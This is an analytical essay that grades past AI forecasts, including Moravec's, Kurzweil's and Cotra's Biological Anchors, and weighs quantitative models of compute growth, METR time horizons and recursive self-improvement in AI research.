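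### Grading the predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who brought the argument to a wide audience, estimated in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Moravec also made shorter-range predictions about robots in *The Universal Robot* (1991) and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). The table separates forecasts about machines from forecasts about what the machines would do.

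| Forecast | Hardware | Result | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Brain's power for $1 million by 1986 | Missed | Human equivalence within reach by 1986 | Missed |
| Moravec's *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million by 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 | Met early | Human-level machines by about 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, 1991 | 1,000 times more power in ten years | Met | Robots with reptile-like competence | Missed |
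| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second in supercomputers by 2008 and home computers by 2030 | Met early | Humanlike robots before 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by 2019 | Missed | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Moravec, 2000 | 5,000 MIPS for robots by 2010 | Met | Robots that can do almost any simple chore by 2010 | Missed |

The 1976 forecast was as wrong about hardware as about capability. Moravec had expected a million dollars to buy roughly a million MIPS by the mid-1980s. By his later figures, a workstation of that period cost $10,000 and provided 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about 100 MIPS. The forecasts of processor speed he made from 1988 onwards were much more accurate. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that reached 10¹³ FLOP/s for about $5 million, and in 2017 a $699 graphics card passed that speed. Nvidia's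 RTX 3080 launched at the same price in 2020 and peaks at about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That meets Moravec's 1998 target ten years early, provided that matrix arithmetic on short numbers counts as general computing. A thousand dollars' worth of such cards is still more than a hundredfold short of Kurzweil's target.

Memory has lagged. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would also take 100 million megabytes of memory, but the RTX 3080 has about 10,000. In 2000 he expected computers to have 100 billion bits of memory (12.5 gigabytes) as standard within five years, but ordinary PCs in 2005 had about 1 gigabyte or less.

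All three capability forecasts that have come due failed, two of them even though the hardware arrived. Moravec graded one of these himself. Computers for research robots went from about 1 MIPS in 1990 to 1,000 in 2000, the thousandfold increase he had predicted, but he rated the result as guppylike, not reptile-like as he had expected. The target date of his 1988 forecast is disputed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that he predicted human-level AI for 2010, but in *Mind Children* 2010 is the date for a $10 million supercomputer with human-equivalent computing power, and a separate section puts intelligent machines forty years away.

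Matching the brain's estimated speed was not enough to produce human-like AI. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody had a program that could make it work anything like a human mind. The estimate also doesn't seem to be a minimum, at least for language. A model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek's R1, needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, a twenty-fifth of Moravec's figure.

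One reason is that his estimate covers running a mind but not the learning that produces it. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years. OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was still far from able to do most human work. A forecast of AI progress therefore needs an estimate of training compute, which may be much larger than the amount of computation a brain performs in a lifetime.

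### How Biological Anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 tried to supply one. It became the best-known AI forecast of its time, and Scott Alexander went back over it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Cotra first estimated the training compute that a transformative AI system would need with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the figure, so she based several guesses on biology. One was the computation that a brain does while a person grows up, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The highest was all the computation that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Her report gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP for this (Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵).

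Other guesses lay between these extremes and were based on how much experience a neural network comparable to the brain would need. That depends on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Training needs 3,600 times as much compute if each trial takes an hour instead of a second, and about 30 million times as much if it takes a year. Cotra gave each guess a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

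She then used the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices to estimate how much compute a developer could afford in each future year. She also estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. For each possible requirement, the forecast date was the first year in which a developer could afford enough compute, after allowing for better algorithms. Weighting these dates gave a median of about 2050.

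### Twelve orders of magnitude

To the nearest order of magnitude, GPT-3 had used 10²³ FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, somewhere near the middle of Cotra's guesses, leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

years to close the gap = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on hers, with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Astral Codex Ten, both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices, even though nobody was building data centres on today's scale when they made their forecasts. They ignored the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to raise efficiency by 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, which means efficiency triples each year.

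| Growth in effective compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original model | 30 |
| 3.6× | Cotra's and Davidson's expectation, by Alexander's account | 22 |
| 4.7× | The same, with compute growth corrected | 18 |
| 8.3× | The same, with algorithmic progress corrected | 13 |
| 10.7× | Both corrected | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward by nearly nine years, compared with less than four for correcting only compute. Alexander was therefore right that one parameter caused most of the error.

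Alexander uses the figure of 3.6× a year for two different quantities. In Epoch AI's measurements, it is the growth in physical compute, and better methods add a further 3×, for a total of about 10.7×. Alexander also gives 3.6× as the growth in effective compute, including better methods, that Cotra and Davidson expected. At that rate, the gap would close by about 2042, well before Cotra's median. At the 2.5× that Crox gives for Davidson's original settings, it would close after 30 years, in 2050. Growth slows in the later years of Davidson's model, so a constant rate can't reproduce it exactly, but 2.5× looks like the better summary of what the forecasters expected.

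Alexander also reports that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then cut the training compute required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, judging that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. This moved the date to late 2028, and allowing for slower growth in compute and for other scenarios brought Crox's average to 2030. About half of the correction therefore comes from measurement, and the rest comes from Crox's opinion of what the models of 2024 could do.

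Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress began with her main source, the study of image classifiers, whose 16-month halving time is equivalent to a 68 percent improvement a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative system. On a log scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error, and the choice of image classifiers for the rest. Alexander blames the use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, because measuring against an easy target understates progress. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

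The corrected figure is also uncertain, because Anson Ho's interval for current software progress runs from 2× to 50× a year. With compute growing 3.6× a year, 2× software progress gives 14 years and 50× gives little more than five.

### Yudkowsky, Nostalgebraist and Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to the whole method. He argued that brains and neural networks work differently, so the compute one uses doesn't determine how much the other needs, and there is no reason for human-level AI to appear in the year when the two amounts match. He also expected new ideas whose effect could not be represented by a steady rate of efficiency improvement. In 1900 no engine would have been enough to make an aeroplane work, but twenty years later a modest one was. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones first.

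The blogger Nostalgebraist accepted the framework for the sake of argument and examined which inputs determined its answer. He concluded that the answer depended largely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough cheap compute almost any requirement eventually becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

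If chips give 1.49× more calculation per dollar each year, they supply about 17 percent of the corrected growth of 10.7× a year, on a log scale. If they stopped improving while spending, run length and methods kept their pace, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take 14 years to close instead of 12. Chip improvement mattered far more in the slower original forecast, where stopping it would lengthen the time from 22 years to 32.

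The most practical criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who said Cotra had made her forecast overconfident by entering several growth rates as single values instead of ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A range for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance and shown how much the forecast depended on its least researched number.

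Alexander defends the report, arguing that its basic assumptions held up. More compute did produce better AI, and scaling laws mostly held. The most implausible anchors hardly affected the average, because the very high and very low ones cancelled out. He sees the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a change in the trend, but one too small to be the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had in mind.

Critics of this defence cite reasoning models as a case where training compute alone was a poor guide to progress. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the model before, but GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4. A forecaster who counted only training compute would have expected much less from GPT-5. The critics also argue that, even if the method's errors cancel out, a sensible average is no reason to trust a method that gives real weight to the computation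 nematodes perform over their lifetimes.

Reasoning models seem to support Yudkowsky's argument only in part. They changed which compute mattered, as his argument suggests, but capability still depended on hardware. The critics are right that nothing in biology guarantees that the extreme anchors will cancel out. They cancelled because of the weights Cotra chose.

### What a good fit after correction proves

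With corrected growth rates, Cotra's method gives a date of about 2032, close to what many forecasters now expect. This match is weak evidence for the anchors, because at 10.7× growth a year, changing the compute requirement tenfold moves the date by less than a year. A requirement a thousand times smaller gives 2029, and one a thousand times larger gives 2035. Any of these dates would look reasonable today, so we can't infer from the match whether the requirement is 10³², 10³⁵ or 10³⁸ FLOP.

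The comparison is also with other people's expectations, since human-level AI hasn't arrived. The people who now expect it around 2030 have seen the same data on compute and algorithms that went into the correction, so it is unsurprising that the forecasts agree.

The retrospective shows that Cotra forecast spending and chip prices fairly well in 2020, and that expressing better methods as a multiple of compute was a workable way to track progress. The later steps in the forecast were much weaker, and an error in one growth rate compounded every year.

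Extrapolating capability directly over a short period has produced more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. On a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the forecast was 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. Forecasters did worse on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. Cotra finished third out of the 421, so generally bad judgement is unlikely to explain her miss in 2020.

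The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Developers use revenue to pay for chips, so an error of this size matters when forecasting compute from what they can afford.

### Time horizons if compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines, without drawing on biology, how METR's time horizon would change if growth in compute slowed. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate.

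Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, in turn improves through experiments:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ expresses how much faster discovery goes when E rises, and β expresses how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Assuming that training and experimental compute grow in step, this gives

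growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods don't change. Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods were nearly the same. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families, or 95 percent after they adjusted for models trained with a poor balance of parameters and text. They estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The data cover about four orders of magnitude, but they come from only two families, many of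 the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the trend flattens somewhat at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. The model then predicts a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

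A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 4.3 years at the old rate and 8.6 at half that rate. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening line may indicate, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

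The result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI labour would speed up research while compute stayed constant. Including human researchers as another driver changes the result little. By their rough calculation, halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

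But two straight lines over the same years can't show that compute caused the algorithmic progress. If methods kept improving at the paper's estimated rate of about 3.5× a year regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about 26 percent, given the paper's γ and a seven-month doubling time. The actual slowdown would probably be between 26 and 50 percent, and narrowing that range would require experiments that vary a research team's compute.

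### What horizons did in 2026

The horizon grew faster than its earlier pace of doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. At seven months per doubling, the best model of February 2026 should have reached about 6.5 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. METR had meanwhile lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent, too little to explain the difference. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that METR's horizon at 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.2 months.

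If the horizon's growth were strictly proportional to that of compute, a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute to have grown 1.75 times as fast on a log scale. A laboratory whose compute had been growing 4× a year would have needed about 11× a year. Epoch AI's figures for spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, combined with better chips, imply roughly 4.5× to 6× a year. So something besides total compute sped up the horizon's growth, most likely the new methods for training reasoning models. The proportional rule underestimated growth in this case, and it has not been tested in a slowdown because the leading laboratories' compute has kept growing fast.

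The faster pace also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings away. It would arrive around May 2027 at four months per doubling, or in early 2028 at seven. Both dates fall before or around the start of OpenAI's projected slowdown. A horizon of one working year needs another 3.6 doublings, so a slowdown is more likely to delay it. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it will need longer tasks before anybody can check these dates.

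## Models of self-improvement: what hardware contributes and where it limits

Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast assumes that AI systems don't speed up AI research. If they do, each improvement in AI helps produce the next one sooner, and progress could be much faster than a forecast that extrapolates past trends would suggest.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats whether it would follow as an open question about returns on investment. Good's argument gives a strong reason to think such a machine would contribute to its own improvement,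 but improvement accelerates only if the machine's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next one.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) puts a hardware version of the argument into equations. The equations describe a community of computer scientists that includes machines as capable as people. In them, c is the size of the community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on machines. Both c and x start at 1.

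yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

Solomonoff estimated that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, a growth rate of 0.173. Once machines have doubled the research community, the next doubling of computing power per dollar takes about two years. Cheaper computing then adds researchers faster, and they make computing cheaper still. In these equations, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

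If one year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices (R = 0.1), that date is about 11 years away. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to less than five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than 21. Spending changes the date less than one might expect because the feedback accounts for most of the progress.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He expected prices to fall 1,000-fold in forty years, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million around 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would then arrive about 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer apply, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

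Spending passed the level Solomonoff had in mind long ago. But the equations start with machines that can already do a computer scientist's work, and cheap hardware doesn't provide the program they would need. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was developing a general theory of problem solving, which he estimated would take 1 to 50 years.

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity* (1996) has a simpler version. Suppose human researchers double the speed of chips in 24 months. If the researchers are instead programs running on those chips, each doubling also doubles how fast they think, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 48 months.

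Now suppose that 6 months of each doubling is factory time, which faster thinking can't shorten. Only the other 18 months shrink.

| Doubling | Months if all the work speeds up | Months with 6 months of factory time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.25 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Eventual pace | 0 | 6 |

Growth no longer becomes infinite once the model includes factory time. After 48 months, chips have not quite completed their third doubling. Growth eventually settles at two doublings a year, or 4× annually. In ten years, chips would become about 16,000 times faster, compared with 32 times at the old pace. Manufacturers can reduce the delay by working on several generations at once, but the researchers don't think any faster until the new chips are running.

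In *Re: Singularity*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1998) said the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible forecast. He said nobody had justified assuming that the doubling time, measured in the researchers' own time, would stay the same forever, or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. He also considered the scenario too pessimistic, because it makes researchers faster but no more intelligent.

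Chip designers already use computers to design chips, yet doubling times haven't been getting shorter. *Sustained Strong Recursion* addresses this with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have to work on computers from 1998. It argues that they would lose time but that progress wouldn't fall back to its 1998 level, because people still do much of the thinking and their brains don't speed up with the chips. On that view, the feedback from faster chips to faster chip design is weak today and would strengthen as machines took over more of the engineers' work.

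### Harder ideas and Thorstad's objections

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. By the 2010s, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that physical resources are finite. He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has produced much slower growth in what computers can do.

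Bloom's figures weaken the case for the hardware loop less than they appear to. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled roughly 21 times, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. If that ratio held, the loop would accelerate as long as each doubling of density raised chip research effort by more than a fifth of a doubling, or about 15 percent. Better computers might not make human engineers that much more productive, but AI systems doing the research would probably gain that much from running on denser chips, if denser chips were still faster.

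Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Intel, whose research spending grew exponentially while its chips improved at a faster exponential rate. He argued that anyone who thinks rising difficulty will prevent an intelligence explosion needs a difficulty curve that also fits this history. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the work. But the end of Dennard scaling and the rising cost of factories have already made progress harder. An estimate of five doublings per doubling of effort, based mostly on decades when progress was easier, is probably too high for the next decade.

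Thorstad's point about slow steps, which the factory example illustrates, is harder to answer. A slow step turns an explosion into a finite acceleration, but growth could still be much faster than today's. Physical limits likewise cap the process without determining how quickly it reaches that cap.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cites chess as an example of slow growth in what computers can do, because ratings rose in a nearly straight line while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. But the Elo rating scale is logarithmic, and chess ratings don't measure how much research a better system does, which is what self-improvement depends on. Human brains have about four times the cortex of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks people get far more than four times the practical benefit. He concludes from many such cases that no single law governs returns to intelligence.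 That seems right, so the returns have to be measured in AI research itself.

### Which input is scarce?

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked whether hardware or software would hold back the first human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, the right program exists but needs the world's most expensive computers, so its influence grows gradually as chips get cheaper. If software is the limit, suitable chips are already plentiful when somebody finds the program, and its owner can run many copies at once. For example, if computing power per dollar grows 1.49× a year and the program is found ten years after the hardware for one copy first became affordable, the same money buys enough hardware to run about 54 copies.

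Language models don't fit neatly into either case, because training them takes far more compute than running them. Hardware can limit how soon a developer can train a model, but the same chips can then run many copies of it. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could in principle generate about 8 million tokens a second at 40 percent utilisation, enough for 160,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Slow memory would reduce that number considerably, but the copies would still outnumber any laboratory's staff.

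A large supply of AI researchers speeds up progress only if they are good enough and have the other inputs they need. Newer models are meant to express both conditions in quantities that laboratories could measure.

### When a loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with people, chips and other outside inputs held constant. In their main model, research effort R improves algorithmic efficiency A, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The equation for efficiency is the one that Whitfill and colleagues used, with research effort in place of experimental compute:

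rate of improvement in A ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to R^λ / A^β.

Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent. Harder ideas then lower its growth rate by β percent. But higher efficiency also raises capability by p percent, and each of those percentage points raises research effort by q percent. Effort therefore rises by p × q percent, which raises the growth rate by λ × p × q percent. Growth speeds up if this gain is larger than the loss:

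(λ / β) × q × p > 1

The three factors are the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. If growth has been steady, the gain from rising effort must have balanced the loss from ideas becoming harder to find. The return to research then equals the growth in log efficiency divided by the growth in log research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the three factors.

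| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort each grow about 3× a year |
| Response of effort to capability | 0.09 | 9 percent more effort per ECI point |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 6.5 ECI points when efficiency rises 2.718-fold |
| Product | about 0.6 | |

With the other two values fixed, the product reaches 1 when one ECI point adds about 15 percent to research effort (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the product would reach 1 only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

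The 9 percent comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model. For the later model, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Growth of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four.

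This estimate is probably too high. The staff were judging a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the researchers call the fourfold figure a likely overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would lower the product to between 0.14 and 0.28. Research also needs more than labour, and salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If that share measures labour's contribution to research, quadrupling each person's output raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.2.

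The 6.5 figure may also be too high, because it comes from a regression across all models. Using the 4 to 5 points found within model families instead would give a product near 0.4.

AI's help can make progress much faster even when the loop's product is below 1. A constant product of 0.6, for example, multiplies the long-run growth caused by outside inputs by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, as long as those inputs keep growing. If they stop growing, progress slows. The product may also be rising, because recent models contribute far more to research than early ones did.

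### What changes if efficiency grows 10× a year

The return to research depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The calibration uses the older estimate of 3× a year, but Anson Ho's newer estimate is 10×, with an interval from 2× to 50×. Changing only this input gives the following products.

| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.6 |
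| 6× | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50× | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The result passes the threshold if efficiency grows about 6.5× a year, which is well inside Ho's interval. An equally defensible estimate of efficiency growth therefore reverses the calculation's apparent conclusion that self-sustaining acceleration is ruled out at present, so 0.6 is not a reliable measure of the distance from the threshold.

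The 1.2 figure is also not good evidence that acceleration has begun, because its inputs leave no room for any benefit from larger training runs. At 6.5 points for each 2.718-fold gain, efficiency growth of 10× a year should by itself add 15 points a year to the index, but the frontier has gained about 14 a year. If training compute had also grown 5× a year, the two together should have added 25 points a year. To match the observed 14, the 6.5 would have to fall to about 3.6, which would lower the product from 1.2 to 0.7.

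The case for 1.2 therefore holds only if the best models have gained very little from extra training compute. That is possible, given how little training compute grew from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but there are no public figures for 2026 to confirm it.

The estimate of research effort could also be wrong. Ho's 10× includes gains from better training data, which laboratories pay for, so that spending belongs in research effort. If effort also grew 10× a year, the return to research would be 1 again. Effort may have grown particularly fast in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had increased 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave these assistants out because nobody outside the laboratories knows what they cost relative to staff and experiments.

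### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

The calibration treats the response of research effort to capability as fixed. That response would weaken if AI supplied plenty of ideas but the laboratory lacked the compute to test them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If σ is high, a laboratory short of compute can compensate with more thinking, such as choosing experiments more carefully. At σ = 0, thinking and compute are useful only in fixed proportions.

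Suppose compute and labour start out equally important and compute stays constant. The standard formula gives these increases in research effort.

| σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is below 1, adding AI researchers while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises, and in that case human researchers could cause one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find.

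They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories respond to a small price change by buying a lot more compute per researcher, compute is a good substitute for labour. Their first regression gives σ = 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use six times as much of it per researcher.

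The second regression counts experiments instead of FLOP and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run. This reverses the price trend. If a FLOP costs half as much but a frontier run takes ten times as many, each experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

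How much hardware limits self-improvement therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what happens at full scale. If they do, large numbers of AI researchers can test many ideas on fixed hardware. If they don't, the number of useful experiments stays small even as methods become more efficient, because the same improvements also raise the standard for a frontier model. The evidence from past methods is mixed. Small tests would have missed much of the Transformer's advantage, but many later improvements help about equally at every scale. AI could also ease this limit by getting better than people at extrapolating from small runs, a possibility Whitfill and Wu mention but leave out of their estimates.

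The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every case. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which probably helps explain why that regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

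Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The error is harmless if the true ratio was constant, because it multiplies every figure by the same amount, but either estimate of σ could be wrong if experiments took a growing share over the decade. Similar estimates exist for Chinese developers and for the OLMo 3 family of open models, so OpenAI's emphasis on experiments doesn't look unusual.

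The 90 percent figure is good evidence that laboratories value experiments highly. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with a thousand times as many researchers, because it describes the mix they chose when researchers were scarce and expensive.

Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023) and found that they put more weight on talent than on compute. But most AI researchers don't train frontier models, and the survey came before AI could do much of researchers' work. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent.

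Neither survey shows how well labour can replace compute at a frontier laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, the two would be complements. A better but more expensive test would assign researchers and compute to teams at random.

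Experiments aren't the only possible bottleneck. Some methods pay off only in large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the laboratory gets more chips.

Uneven progress can have the same effect. Suppose two procedures each use half the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that procedure's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that stops when the remaining compute goes to procedures it can't improve.

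### More capable researchers or more of them

A laboratory gains research labour when AI learns new tasks and when it does familiar tasks with less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If AI needs less compute but can't take over more tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more work if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient.

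The two kinds of progress have separate returns, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the log growth in output per unit of inference compute divided by the log growth in research staff. Output per unit of compute grows about 2.5× a year and research staff about 2.4×, so the return is 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

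The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the return from METR's time horizon. The lengths of METR's test tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth due to larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

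This suggests that AI is learning new tasks quickly enough and that efficiency is the weaker of the two. However, the 60 percent figure is doubtful. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, so one year of growth would automate more than 90 percent of the remaining human-only research. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software and research work, and they leave out much of what makes a research project hard to delegate, such as deciding what is worth studying.

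In simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. As in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the outcome depends largely on the rate of efficiency growth.

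The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute for experiments and training. Including those inputs as bottlenecks would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely.

### Software, chips and revenue

AI can also improve itself, though more slowly, by increasing the supply of hardware, either through better chip designs or through revenue that pays for more chips.

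| Loop | What improves | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and model designs | Experiments and training runs on existing chips |
| Chip design | Computing power per chip or per dollar | Manufacturing, installation and physical limits |
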